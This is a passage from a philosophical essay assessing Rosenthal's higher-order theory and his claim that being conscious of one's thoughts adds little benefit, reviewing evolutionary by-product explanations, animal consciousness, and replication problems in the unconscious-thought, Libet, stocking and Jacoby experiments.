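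Rolls proposes that higher-order thoughts evolved to make this kind of correction possible. He limits the benefit to complicated plans that are used only once, because people can learn fixed rules slowly by trial and error. He finds it implausible that a creature could think about its own thoughts in this way without it feeling like something, though he admits that this step of his theory involves "an element of 'mystery'".

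Rosenthal replies that a mistaken step will probably conflict with something the person already believes, and that the person can tell from the conflict where the mistake is. If the driver plans to take the toll road but also believes that he has no money, his plan conflicts with his belief because he would have to pay the toll. He can find the problem without inspecting his thoughts.

This works only if the person already has a belief that conflicts with the faulty step. The man with the dog had no such belief, because he had every reason to expect his sister to ring. His expectation that the neighbour would let the dog out conflicts with his discovery that nobody did, but this shows only that some step went wrong. Looking for conflicting beliefs will also miss a bad inference with a believable conclusion. Someone may reason that roses have thorns, this bush has thorns, and therefore it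 is a rose. If the bush also looks like a rose, the conclusion will not conflict with anything he believes.

Rosenthal could better reply that people can find many mistakes by thinking about the world. "Perhaps she never rang" is a thought about the man's sister, not about his own mind. He does have to remember what he had planned, but remembering a plan does not make the earlier planning conscious. Rolls himself describes a state as conscious when the person has a roughly simultaneous thought about being in it, and the man is diagnosing his plan hours later. He may go through the plan again and be aware of each step, but Rolls would then have to show that this awareness helps him do better than he would just by going through the steps.

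### Multiplying 63 by 78

Rosenthal accepts that people do one kind of reasoning more efficiently when it is conscious, namely applying explicit rules, as in arithmetic. Someone multiplying 63 by 78 may mutter that sixty 78s are 4,680, that three more make 234, and that the total is 4,914. The person is aware of each step, and this seems to help.

Rosenthal thinks people do arithmetic most efficiently in words because they learn its rules by applying them in words. Putting a thought into words also makes the speaker aware of having it, he argues, because adults switch easily between saying "It's raining" and "I think it's raining". Verbalising the steps therefore causes both the efficiency and the awareness, and the efficiency need not depend on the awareness.

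Rosenthal concedes that some kinds of behaviour "almost certainly" occur only when the relevant volitions or desires are conscious, but suggests that whatever produces the behaviour may also make those states conscious. He gives a similar reply to the idea that psychoanalysis relieves neurosis by making troubling desires conscious. Psychoanalysts themselves hold that repression causes the symptoms, so lifting the repression could both relieve the symptoms and make the patient aware of the desires.

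Such cases could always have a common cause, but they could also involve a causal chain. Putting the steps into words might make someone aware of them, and that awareness might then help him, perhaps by letting him notice that he is unsure of a step and should repeat it. Comparing people who verbalise the steps equally well but differ in whether they are aware of their thoughts would help decide between these explanations. Such people should be very hard to find if, as Rosenthal holds, verbalising brings the awareness with it.

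In the 2012 discussion, the psychologist Axel Cleeremans said he would be convinced that people can do mental arithmetic unconsciously if someone could compute 63 × 78 without awareness. Rosenthal answered that even if nobody can, awareness need not contribute to the calculation. This time he suggested a different common cause. A demanding calculation may involve stronger neural signals, and these may make the states conscious. He added that co-occurrence alone is no evidence whatsoever of a causal role, which is too strong. If people managed hard calculations only when aware of doing them, this would be some reason to suspect that awareness helps, though a weak one until somebody had tested the alternatives.

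Dienes then mentioned a 1976 experiment by Stevenson in which hypnotised people repeatedly added seven to a two-digit number by automatic writing, apparently without being aware of it. They got 26 answers right in a minute, compared with 31 when they did the task consciously. Nobody had checked in this experiment whether they were reporting their lack of awareness honestly, so Dienes did not regard the matter as closed. If their reports were accurate, they could do the sums without awareness but got about a sixth fewer right. This comes fairly close to the comparison that Rosenthal's explanation makes hard to arrange, since people expressed their answers in both conditions but were aware of doing the sums in only one. However, hypnosis or automatic writing may have slowed them for other reasons, and it is not clear that a difference of this size would be significant enough to count against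 Rosenthal.

### Two concessions

People who misjudge why they did something sometimes credit themselves with beliefs and desires they do not have. According to higher-order theory, they have mistaken higher-order thoughts. Dienes suggested to Rosenthal that such thoughts might influence people's later thinking, because people believe them, and Rosenthal grants that the thoughts might therefore "play a significant role". For example, a man who took a job on impulse but thinks he wanted the money may start to judge other jobs by their pay. Rosenthal nevertheless sets the effect aside, saying that people confabulate mainly to make their beliefs and desires seem well-founded to themselves or others, and that this is usually brief and has little effect on what they think and want.

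He gives no evidence that the effect passes so quickly. There is also no reason to limit the suggestion to mistaken thoughts. If a false higher-order thought can influence later thinking, so can an accurate one, which seems more likely to do some good. Rosenthal relies on such an influence to explain why Jacoby's subjects leave out only the words they consciously saw. On his account, their intention to follow the instruction interacts mainly with higher-order thoughts that they have seen those words. One laboratory task does not establish a stable benefit, but if higher-order thoughts often helped people follow instructions, that would be a stable benefit.

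Rosenthal also concedes that the paper does not settle anything about perception, where others have proposed different benefits of consciousness. Jeffrey Gray argued that conscious perception makes late error detection possible. Rosenthal replies that people can detect changes they do not consciously see, so late error detection may not require consciousness either. Lawrence Weiskrantz, known for his work on blindsight, argued that people can think flexibly about what they perceive only if they perceive it consciously. Rosenthal calls this proposal important and says he cannot do it justice, but he later sketches a common-cause reply. He suggests that when people think flexibly about something they perceive, they very likely also have higher-order thoughts about perceiving it, and the benefit may come from the flexible thinking alone.

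The content argument does not by itself apply to perception, because it is about the rationality of thoughts and desires, and people do not see a red light rationally or irrationally. To extend it, Rosenthal would have to say what a perception contributes to someone's thinking and behaviour, and then show that it contributes about as much when it is unconscious.

### Uselessness as evidence

Dretske objects that higher-order theories leave consciousness without a function, but Rosenthal argues that this counts in their favour. On these theories, a conscious state is a first-order state together with a separate awareness of it. One would expect most of its useful effects to come from the first-order state, so the theories predict that being conscious adds little. Rosenthal says he has reached the same conclusion by arguments that do not depend on any higher-order theory, and that these arguments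 therefore support such theories.

The arguments give the theory independent support only if they do not assume it. The content argument meets this condition, since none of its premises mentions higher-order thoughts, but some of the replies rely on the theory. Rosenthal's claim that monitoring need not make desires conscious depends on his view of what a higher-order thought must represent, and his explanation of mental arithmetic depends on his view that verbalising a thought brings a higher-order thought with it. Without these replies, he could still say that people can think rationally without being aware of their thoughts, but he would have much less reason to say that the awareness adds little.

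Evidence that consciousness is useless also favours a theory only over rivals that make uselessness less likely. Dretske's and Baars's theories do, because each includes a use in its account of what consciousness is. But the evidence does not favour higher-order theories over epiphenomenalism, which holds that consciousness has no effects and is therefore useless.

It is also doubtful that higher-order theories as a group predict that consciousness has little use. The transitivity principle leaves open how useful it is to be aware of one's mental states, and so does the claim that this awareness is a separate thought. To derive the prediction, Rosenthal has to add that higher-order thoughts have little use, which is nearly what the evidence is supposed to establish. Armstrong and Rolls, who also hold higher-order theories, assume the awareness is useful, so if Rosenthal is right about function,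 his arguments count against their theories too.

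## Why thoughts would become conscious if it does not help

Biologists often explain a widespread trait by how it helps the organism. People are aware of many of their own thoughts and desires, and if this does them little good, Rosenthal has to explain why it happens. Most writers on the evolution of consciousness begin by looking for a benefit. Fitch, Allen and Roskies treat its adaptive function as a central question in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on the subject. Rosenthal proposes instead that people became aware of their thoughts as a by-product of learning to talk about minds.

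### From other people's thoughts to one's own

Rosenthal adapts a story that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told in 1956. Sellars imagined people who could talk about the things around them but had no words for thoughts, until one of them proposed that inner events cause what people say. Rosenthal's speakers likewise start with thoughts and desires that are all unconscious, and have no idea that they have any. He describes four steps:

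1. *The speakers explain one another's behaviour by inner causes.* A man says that the bridge is closed and turns back, and his neighbour supposes that something inside him produced both the remark and the turn. Remarks differ in meaning, so their causes must differ in matching ways, and this gives the neighbour the idea of a state with content. The benefit is large, because people who can work out what others think and want can deal with them in more elaborate ways.
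2. *They apply the theory to themselves.* The man hears himself say that the bridge is closed and infers that he must think so. He knows his own thought no more directly than he knows his neighbour's, so the thought remains unconscious. Rosenthal holds that such inferences already serve all the relevant social purposes.
3. *The inference becomes automatic.* With practice, the man stops noticing that he is drawing a conclusion. It now seems to him that he simply knows what he thinks, so his thought is conscious. Rosenthal sees no further benefit here.
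4. *The man no longer needs to say anything.* Being disposed to say that the bridge is closed is enough to make him think that he thinks so. The disposition to speak is useful, but in Rosenthal's view the higher-order thought adds nothing to it.

In *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, Rosenthal (2025) tells a similar story about children. A child learns from adults to describe what she and other people think. She then learns that whenever she is inclined to say something, she can also say that she thinks it. This version is easier to believe because it does not assume a prehistoric people who lacked the idea of a thought. But Rosenthal does assume that the child is at first aware of being inclined to say things, much as she might be aware of being inclined to get up. Being aware of an inclination to say "It's raining" is quite close to being aware of thinking that it is raining,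 so he may be starting with some of the self-awareness he wants to explain.

### Faster and more often

Rosenthal admits that seemingly direct awareness "might occur more rapidly and more often" than awareness based on observing oneself, but he denies that its seeming direct adds any function. He also argues that people must already have been very good at inferring their own thoughts before they could do it automatically, so they would have gained little from doing it automatically.

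But speed and frequency are often benefits. A child who sounds out every letter may read accurately, but a fluent reader will finish the same book much sooner. Or suppose a dinner guest is about to tell his host that the soup is too salty. If he can learn his opinion only by hearing himself say it, he learns it when his host does, too late to keep it to himself. If being inclined to say it is enough, he can know his opinion beforehand and say something more polite.

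Rosenthal could reply that the guest's wish to be polite might block the remark without any higher-order thought, as he argued about executive function. He could also say that practice makes self-knowledge fast and, separately, makes it seem direct. If so, someone whose self-knowledge was equally fast but felt like an inference would do just as well.

That may be true, but Rosenthal is now comparing two people who are both aware of their thoughts, one directly and one by inference, rather than a person who is aware of his thought and one who is not. If knowing one's own thoughts is useful, and people mostly know them directly, then people benefit from their thoughts being conscious, even if they could have got some of that benefit more slowly in another way. Rosenthal has a fair argument that it matters little whether awareness *seems* direct, but this does not show that being aware matters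 little.

### How perceptions become conscious

Rosenthal thinks that babies and many animals perceive things consciously, although they cannot talk, so he needs a different explanation for perceptions. He gave one in his 2005 book *Consciousness and Mind*, and later summarised it as appealing to perceptual error and to the conceptual connection between the qualities of perceptions and the physical properties they make available. One might illustrate this with a bird that pecks at what looks like a red berry and finds that it is a glass bead. To register that it *misperceived* the bead, the bird would have to distinguish how the bead looked from what it was, so it would need a thought about its own seeing.

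Rosenthal says that this explanation, too, does not require the higher-order thoughts to be useful. Yet noticing a misperception seems useful, since it could make the bird more careful next time. He could reply that the bird need only learn that some red things are not berries, but that thought is about the world and would not make the bird's perception conscious.

In 2025 Rosenthal offered a different explanation. A baby has to learn that the sight of its mother's face goes with the sound of her voice, and that surfaces that look curved also feel curved. Neither sight nor hearing can represent such a connection, so he argues that the baby must represent it in thought. The baby has no access to faces and voices apart from the sensations they produce. He concludes that these thoughts are about the baby's own sensations and make those sensations conscious.

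A critic could say that the baby connects a face with a voice and does not have to think about seeing or hearing. On Rosenthal's own view, the tired driver was conscious of the red light without being aware of his perception of it, so it is unclear why a baby must think about its perceptions to think about what it perceives. Even a thought that linked two sensations might not represent *the baby* as having them. In 2008 Rosenthal relied on this distinction between representing a state and representing oneself as being in it when he denied that monitoring one's desires must make them conscious.

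The explanation also fits badly with Rosenthal's claim about function. He says that learning these connections has "great utility", but he credits this to representing the connections and not to the consciousness that comes with it. But the thoughts that represent the connections are supposed to be the same higher-order thoughts that make the perceptions conscious. If those thoughts are useful, it is hard to see why the perceptions' being conscious would not be useful too.

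He could distinguish the baby's general knowledge that certain sights go with certain sounds from its thought, on a particular occasion, that it is seeing such a sight. The general knowledge might then provide all the benefit. But he would still have to explain why the baby also has the particular thoughts, which his theory requires.

### The cost of constant higher-order thoughts

A useless trait is harder to explain if it also takes a lot of resources. According to Rosenthal, Carruthers argued in 2000 that organisms were unlikely to evolve an actual higher-order thought for each conscious state. Carruthers assumed that this would roughly double the demand on the cortex, and thought only a powerful benefit could have justified the increase. He concluded that a conscious state needs only to be *available* to higher-order thought.

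Rosenthal doubts that the demand would double, though he offers no estimate of his own. He also doubts that being disposed to have higher-order thoughts would demand much less than having them, and he points out that traits sometimes spread even though they are useless or slightly harmful. Finally, he objects that being disposed to think about something does not make a person conscious of it. This objection may count against Carruthers's theory, but it does not show that actual higher-order thoughts would be any less demanding.

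Rosenthal's account of language suggests a better reply. If people become aware of their thoughts through practice at a skill they use anyway, a separate system for this awareness did not have to evolve. People also seem to have only a few conscious thoughts at a time, so thoughts about them might require few mental resources. The demand on resources is a more serious problem for perception, because someone who glances down a busy street may consciously see many details at once.

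### Consciousness as a spandrel

A spandrel is a curved area between the arches that hold up a dome. Artists often decorate spandrels, but they exist because a dome resting on arches leaves gaps. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the word for traits that arise as by-products of other traits. The navel, for example, has no use itself but is what remains of the umbilical cord, which was useful.

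Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, propose that consciousness may be a by-product of complex brains or an accident that spread by chance. They mean what Block calls phenomenal consciousness, so their proposal is broader than Rosenthal's and does not depend on a higher-order theory. Like Rosenthal, they distinguish having no function from having no effects.

Robinson and colleagues argue that natural selection depends on what organisms do and the resources they use to do it, so it cannot favour a conscious way of finding food over an unconscious way that gets the same results with the same resources. But our ancestors may not have had an unconscious way. Robinson and colleagues accept that animals on Earth might depend on consciousness for some tasks that other creatures or machines could do without it. They compare this with DNA, which organisms here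 need to reproduce, although some other genetic mechanism might have worked. Consciousness has a function if animals depend on it in the same way.

It can seem too easy to call any puzzling trait a by-product, so they suggest three conditions:

- The trait must not be so harmful that selection would have removed it.
- It must not have both an obvious benefit and a plausible history of natural selection.
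- There should be at least a hypothesis about what it is a by-product *of*.

For the last condition, they suggest that a sufficiently complex or powerful information-processing system may give rise to experience by a law of nature. Rosenthal's hypothesis is more specific because he names a skill and describes how practising it could produce higher-order thoughts.

Their discussion of harmful by-products also bears on Carruthers's objection. They imagine a species with useful horns whose bright white colour attracts predators. If the horns could be another colour, selection should eventually eliminate the white ones. If they can only be white, the colour will persist as long as the horns are worth having. So if higher-order thoughts are a disadvantage, Rosenthal needs them to be hard to separate from something useful. His account of practice gives some reason to think they are, because people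 who use a skill often enough tend to start using it automatically, whether or not they benefit from doing so.

Robinson and colleagues also discuss evidence against their proposal. During complex partial seizures, people who seem to have lost consciousness may keep driving or playing the piano, but they appear unable to make important decisions or form new plans. This could mean that planning requires consciousness. They reply that the seizure may impair both. That is possible, so the evidence doesn't strongly support either side.

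A by-product can also become useful later. Robinson and colleagues give the example of reading, which may be a by-product of large and complex brains but may well have a function now. The same could be true of being aware of one's thoughts. Even if Rosenthal is right about how this awareness arose, his claim that people gain little from it today still depends on his replies to particular proposals.

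### Animals without language

Rosenthal's explanations imply that many animals have conscious perceptions but that no animal without language has conscious thoughts. He draws the same conclusion about babies. Dennett had concluded from his own theory that animals probably have no conscious mental states. Rosenthal agrees with Dennett that one should start with a theory of human consciousness and then apply it to animals, because behaviour alone can show that an animal has mental states but not whether they are conscious.

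Rosenthal's most striking example is Helen, a rhesus monkey at Cambridge in the 1960s who had lost her primary visual cortex to surgery. She learned to move around obstacles, pick up tiny objects and even catch flies in the air. People with this kind of damage have blindsight, so Rosenthal concludes that Helen did all this unconsciously. If he is right, unconscious vision can do a great deal for a monkey. But the only known person with a comparable total loss, a patient known as TN, avoids obstacles less fluently than Helen did. Rosenthal suggests that TN, who suffered the damage at 52, had relied on conscious vision for too long. Another possibility is that human blindsight is a poor guide to what Helen experienced.

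The neuroscientist Chris Frith asked Rosenthal why animals could not infer thoughts and desires from nonverbal behaviour. In 2008 Rosenthal answered that this probably takes concepts that develop only with language. In 2025 he answered that such behaviour has no content that could match the content of a thought. For example, a dog standing at the door may want to go for a walk, chase the cat or meet its owner, and its behaviour does not settle which, whereas the sentence "I want a walk" states the desire.

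This seems too strict given Rosenthal's reply to Dennett. Dennett doubted that animals without language could have thoughts about mental states, and Rosenthal replies that chimpanzees represent what other chimpanzees can see. An animal that can think of a rival as seeing food might also be able to think of the rival as wanting it. Rosenthal adds that great apes and some monkeys monitor their own cognitive processes. If this monitoring involves higher-order thoughts, they may well be about judgements and memories as well as perceptions.

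In *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, Carruthers gives a simpler explanation of some of this monitoring. Monkeys and dolphins that have to classify a difficult pattern or tone sometimes choose to skip the trial. Carruthers suggests that two beliefs of about equal strength make the animal anxious, and that it tends to take a third option when anxious, without having to think of itself as uncertain. This explanation would protect Rosenthal's claim that animals have no conscious thoughts, but it would also weaken his evidence that they can have higher-order thoughts.

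Rosenthal recommends testing for conscious perception with an experiment that Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published in 1995. They used three macaques that had blindsight on the right side after surgery. The monkeys touched the place on a screen where a stimulus had appeared, and sometimes they could instead touch a place that meant "nothing there". For stimuli on the blind side, they chose "nothing there" whenever they could, but when that option was missing, they often located the stimulus correctly. They never chose "nothing there" for stimuli on the sighted side, and Rosenthal infers that the monkeys saw those stimuli consciously.

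Carruthers objects that a monkey that chooses this option is judging that there is no light, not that it is unaware of one. On his account, visual information still reaches the brain system that guides movement but not the one that informs beliefs, and neither system needs higher-order thoughts. Rosenthal's inference also has a gap, because failing a test for being unconscious does not show that a perception is conscious. The monkeys could be responding to the strength of the signal. Rosenthal himself says that unconscious perceptions are typically weaker than conscious ones, and uses this to question other people's claims about what consciousness makes possible.

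Rosenthal does not think that the ethical treatment of animals should depend on whether their pain is conscious. Conscious pain is worse, he says, but unconscious pain would still disrupt an animal's life, and the animal would still strongly want it to stop. Carruthers doubts that many animals have conscious experiences, but he too argues that their suffering may deserve sympathy even if it is not conscious.

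## How the experiments behind the argument have fared since 2008

Rosenthal backed his 2008 argument with experiments in which people seemed to choose, act or explain themselves without help from awareness. One of these experiments was seven months old when he first presented the paper in September 2006, according to his *Selected Publications*. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce that experiment on a large scale. Neuroscientists have reinterpreted another, and Rosenthal co-wrote one of the reinterpretations.

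### Choosing a car without thinking about it

In *On Making the Right Choice* (2006), Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues gave people either four or twelve facts about each of four imaginary cars. One car had 75% good features, two had 50% and one had 25%. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while the others spent that time solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose a car afterwards. With four facts per car, people who had thought about the choice generally picked the best car. With twelve, only 25% of them did, compared with 60% of those who had solved anagrams, according to *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making*. Each group had about 20 people, so this was roughly 5 people against 12.

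Dijksterhuis and colleagues also questioned 54 shoppers as they left either IKEA or a department store, and phoned them a few weeks later. Shoppers who had thought more about their purchase were less satisfied with it if they had gone to IKEA, where customers mostly bought furniture, but more satisfied if they had gone to the department store, where customers bought simpler things.

Rosenthal took these findings to confirm that people often think more rationally when their thinking is not conscious. He also argued that they "seem to show the opposite" of Rolls's view that people need higher-order thoughts to correct complicated plans.

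Even if the findings were sound, they would not fit Rosenthal's purpose very well. Dijksterhuis and colleagues use "conscious thought" to mean thinking about a problem while attending to it, whereas Rosenthal uses it to mean thinking of which the person is aware. The two groups differed in whether they attended to the cars, so a benefit from distraction could show that attention is harmful without showing what awareness does. Choosing a car also involves weighing many facts together, whereas Rolls was writing about plans in which each step depends on the one before.

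Dijksterhuis and colleagues agree that some step-by-step thinking needs conscious attention, and give arithmetic as an example. They took this point from earlier work on following rules, and none of their own four studies involved arithmetic. Rosenthal, however, describes it as something they found, and it led him to his explanation of why people do sums better consciously.

Other psychologists soon raised doubts about the car experiment. Bownds (2006), in *Complex Choices Better Made Unconsciously*, reproduces a letter to *Science* arguing that the facts about the cars were easy to confuse, so four minutes of reflection may simply have muddled people's memories. *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making* points out that nobody in the experiment had to choose immediately. Without such a group, one can't tell whether distraction improved people's choices or deliberation spoiled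 them. (Dijksterhuis had included one in an earlier experiment with apartments, and reported that the distracted people did best.)

In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker (2008) reported a similar experiment with 98 Australian students and did not find that distraction necessarily helped. Acker also combined 17 experiments and found little evidence that distraction gave an advantage. Defenders of the effect replied in 2011 that it appears only under certain conditions, such as when the choice is complex and people see the facts about each option together.

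Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then met all of those conditions with 399 students. Each student chose one of four cars and one of four apartments, making one choice after deliberating and the other after three minutes of word-search puzzles. They picked the best option 61.9% of the time after the puzzles and 58.2% of the time after deliberating, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting only each student's first choice, the figures were 55.2% after the puzzles and 55.6% after deliberating. In six earlier experiments by supporters of the effect, the figures had been 62% after a distracting task and 31% after deliberating.

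Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that their result was about eight times as probable if distraction makes no difference as it would be if distraction had the kind of effect those six experiments suggested. They also gathered 61 published results, including their own, of which 45 showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and 4 favoured deliberation. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but the results in its favour came from small studies. When they corrected for small studies with the opposite result that had probably gone unpublished, the advantage fell to 0.018, or almost nothing. Attempts to show that distraction helps doctors have also had inconsistent results, according to *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015).

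If being conscious adds little, as Rosenthal claims, distracted people should choose about as well as people who deliberate, and they did. He does not need unconscious thinking to be superior, so this outcome seems to suit him even better than an advantage for distracted people would. But Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that most participants had made up their minds while they were still reading about the options. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average. If this suspicion is right, both groups decided while they were paying attention to the facts, and were probably aware of what they thought of them. The experiment would then provide almost no evidence about unconscious thinking, and it would not show that conscious deliberation is useful either.

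### Moving a finger

Libet and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, studied a much simpler kind of decision. They asked people to watch a fast clock, make a small movement whenever they felt like it, and then report where the clock had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that can start a second or more before a movement. It began at least 300 milliseconds before the urge that people reported. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision.

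In 2008 Rosenthal identified the readiness potential with the decision. He took the delay before people become aware of the decision as support for higher-order theories, because a separate thought about a decision could well come slightly after it.

Rosenthal also cited a 1999 study by Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer as a refinement of Libet's. Haggard and Eimer compared movements that followed an early reported urge with movements that followed a late one. The readiness potential did not start earlier when the urge was early. This is awkward for Rosenthal, because if the readiness potential were the decision and awareness followed after a short lag, one would expect early decisions to go with early awareness. Haggard and Eimer did find a link between the urge and a later signal, a difference in activity between the two sides of the brain. But they tested only eight people, and the link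 came largely from two of them.

A more basic problem is that the readiness potential may not be a decision at all. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, suggest that it comes mostly from random fluctuations. In their model, a person moves when activity in the brain's movement system crosses a threshold. If *x* is the level of activity, then in each short interval Δ*t* it changes by

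(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + random noise.

Here *I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, which is present because the participant knows she is supposed to move at some point. The leak, *k*, pulls the activity down more strongly the higher it is. The push and the leak balance when *x* = *I*/*k*, which is below the threshold, so the participant moves when random noise carries the activity over the threshold.

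The build-up appears when researchers align many recordings to the moment of movement and average them. Suppose someone measures the height of the sea at a harbour wall and averages the readings from the seconds before each wave comes over the top. The average will show the water rising, because each set of readings ends at a high point and the times when the water rose and fell back are left out.

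Schurger and colleagues set the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving. With the same parameters, the model reproduced the shape of the readiness potential almost exactly. In a second experiment, they interrupted people with a click at unpredictable times and told them to press a button as fast as possible in response. The model predicted that people would respond fastest when their constantly fluctuating activity happened to be near the threshold already. Their fastest responses did follow half a second of activity that looked more like a readiness potential than the activity before their slowest responses. Because people could not predict the click, this activity could not have been preparation for it.

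Rosenthal accepted this account in *Neural Antecedents of Spontaneous Voluntary Movement* (Schurger, Mylopoulos and Rosenthal, 2016). He and his co-authors identify the decision with the crossing of the threshold, and treat the earlier build-up as a tendency to move that the person is not yet committed to. They still hold that a decision can occur before one is aware of it. Bownds (2016), in *A 50 year misunderstanding of how we decide to initiate action*, quotes their suggestion that people may become aware of the decision "only a brief instant later".

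In 2008 Rosenthal could cite a measured gap of several hundred milliseconds between what he took to be the decision and people's awareness of it. But in the 2012 experiment, people reported the urge about 150 milliseconds before moving, which is roughly when Schurger and colleagues think the commitment occurs. People may still decide first and become aware of it a moment later, but the recordings are no longer evidence of this. The delay is now an assumption that Rosenthal takes from his theory, so it can't also support the theory.

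Some later results count against random fluctuation as a full explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) compared people deciding for themselves when to skip a trial with people skipping on instruction. Brain activity became more uniform from trial to trial before people's own decisions, which suggests some consistent preparation. Discover's *The Ghost of Libet Returns* describes another study, co-authored by Schurger, that looked for similar build-ups when people did not move and found no convincing ones.

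Even if the build-up does involve some preparation, Rosenthal can't simply return to his 2008 reading, because people can still change their minds after it has begun. Bownds describes a game in which people tried to press a button before a computer monitoring their readiness potentials told them to stop. They could usually hold back if the signal came more than 200 milliseconds before they would have moved. Libet had already reported that people could call off a movement at a late stage. Rosenthal replied that the decision to call it off might also start unconsciously, which is possible but is not evidence that it does. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What is the readiness potential*, question whether comparing the start of the build-up with the time of other events is even meaningful.

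Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, looked more directly for the moment of commitment. Their participants looked at pictures of nature and either pressed a button for the next picture or waited for it to appear after a similar delay. A computer could not reliably tell from brain recordings whether someone was about to press the button until about 100 milliseconds beforehand. If this is when people commit themselves, they may feel the urge slightly before the decision rather than after it. But reviewers pointed out that with 15 participants the study could have missed weaker, earlier signals, and that comparing moving with not moving did not isolate the intention to move.

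These experiments no longer support Rosenthal's speculation that the same delay occurs in reasoning. He can still hold that people sometimes act intentionally on decisions they are unaware of, but he needs other examples.

### Giving the wrong reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know why they think or do things. In their best-known example, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and about 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

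Rosenthal reasons that if people are aware of thoughts other than the ones that guided their choice, then rational thinking must be independent of awareness. This argument requires people to be wrong about which thoughts and desires they have, but the shoppers appear to have been wrong only about what caused their preference. On his theory, a conscious preference comes with a higher-order thought such as "I prefer this pair", and the shoppers' thought was true. Rosenthal says that Nisbett and Wilson also studied people who misreport their own states, but the stocking experiment is not a clear case of this.

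The main later criticism is that the shoppers may have been right about what caused their choices. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that people probably examined the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. Position would then have affected the order of comparison, but the immediate reason for each choice would have been how good the pair seemed. A shopper who said she chose her pair for its quality would have been right about her reason, even though she was mistaken in thinking the pair was better.

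Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had raised a more general objection in 1980. They argued that people can report their thoughts quite accurately while thinking them, but have to guess when asked afterwards what caused their actions. Errors in those guesses are weak evidence of whether people were aware of their thoughts at the time.

There is good reason to believe that people sometimes invent explanations for their behaviour. But this shows only that awareness can be mistaken, and a faculty that makes mistakes can still be useful, as memory is. Picking the right-hand pair from four identical pairs of stockings is also not a good example of rational thinking that succeeded without awareness.

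### Leaving out the word you saw

Jacoby's task, in which people see a word such as "reason" and must complete "rea–" with a different word, has held up better. It is also a bigger problem for Rosenthal than the other experiments are.

Larry Jacoby designed the task in 1991 as half of a pair. In the other half, people try to complete the stem *with* the word they saw. Suppose, with probability *C*, a person can control whether she writes the word, and when she can't, it comes to mind automatically with probability *A*. When she tries to use the word, she writes it with probability *C* + (1 − *C*)*A*. When she tries to avoid it, she writes it only if control fails and the word comes to mind anyway, which has probability (1 − *C*)*A*. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives *C*. To take invented numbers, if people write the word 60% of the time when they try to use it and 20%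 of the time when they try to avoid it, then *C* is 40% and *A* is about 33%.

The calculation assumes that control and automatic influence are independent, and critics have disputed this. Many psychologists have used *C* as a measure of conscious perception, which is also risky. If a perception counts as conscious only to the extent that people can control their use of it, the claim that conscious perception gives people control is true by definition. Rosenthal avoids this problem because he counts a word as consciously seen if people are aware of having seen it.

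Rosenthal explains the result by pointing to the instructions, which tell people not to write a word they have just seen. When the word is masked, people think they saw nothing, so writing "reason" does not seem to them to break the rule. He concludes that the experiment doesn't show that intentions have to be conscious. That seems right, since people in both conditions are equally aware of what they intend to do and differ only in their awareness of having seen the word.

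But Rosenthal uses this difference to explain what people write. He says that their intention interacts mainly with higher-order thoughts about having seen the word. Suppose two people see "reason" on the screen, but only one is aware of having seen it. She writes "ready", and the other person writes "reason". According to Rosenthal, the first person succeeds because she thinks that she has seen the word. So her higher-order thought helps her do what she is trying to do.

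This is a real concession, because the useful content belongs to the *higher-order* thought, and on his theory having that thought is what makes the perception conscious. The concession is still consistent with his rejection of epiphenomenalism, and even with the idea that a mental state's effects come from its content, because the thought "I saw 'reason'" has exactly the content that the instruction calls for.

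Rosenthal could say that the experiment is about perception, which his 2008 claim leaves out. But he has since suggested that similar considerations apply to perception, and in this experiment they do not seem to. It is also hard to see why higher-order thoughts could guide people when they are about perceptions but not when they are about beliefs and desires.

He could also say that the task is unusual because its rule is about what people have seen. If someone asks you to raise your hand whenever you feel pain, you will need to be aware of your pain, but this hardly shows what awareness of pain is normally for. Still, people do have to follow such rules outside the laboratory. A witness in court should describe what she saw herself and leave out what her neighbour told her, so she has to know which things she saw. Whether the benefit is "significant" in Rosenthal's sense would depend on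 how often such situations arise and how much they matter.

Rosenthal's best option may be to give up his explanation. A clearly visible word produces a stronger perception than a masked one, and the stronger perception may lead people to believe that "reason" was on the screen. That belief, which is about the screen and not their own minds, might be enough for them to avoid the word. The higher-order thought would then accompany the success without contributing to it. Kristian Sandberg found that people who report only a weak glimpse of the word fail almost as often as those who report seeing nothing. His finding fits the explanation based on perceptual strength. It also fits Rosenthal's, because someone who had only a glimpse may think "I saw something" without thinking "I saw 'reason'". To choose between the explanations, researchers would have to vary people's awareness of the word while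 keeping the strength of the perception the same.

But Rosenthal presents the task as evidence that fits his theory well, because higher-order thoughts explain who succeeds. He has to either adopt the other explanation and lose that support, or keep his own and accept that higher-order thoughts are sometimes useful.

### The argument without its weakest studies

None of the three premises of the content argument depends on the car experiment, Libet's delay or the shoppers' stockings. Without them, Rosenthal can still support the first premise, that thoughts have their content whether or not they are conscious, with everyday cases such as a solution that suddenly occurs to someone. Jacoby's experiment with masked words gives some support to the second premise, that content shapes what mental states cause, since people who saw "reason" without knowing it tended to write that word. But this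 is a case of perception, and the premise is about thoughts and desires. The third premise is about what rationality consists in, so no experiment on cars or finger movements could refute it.

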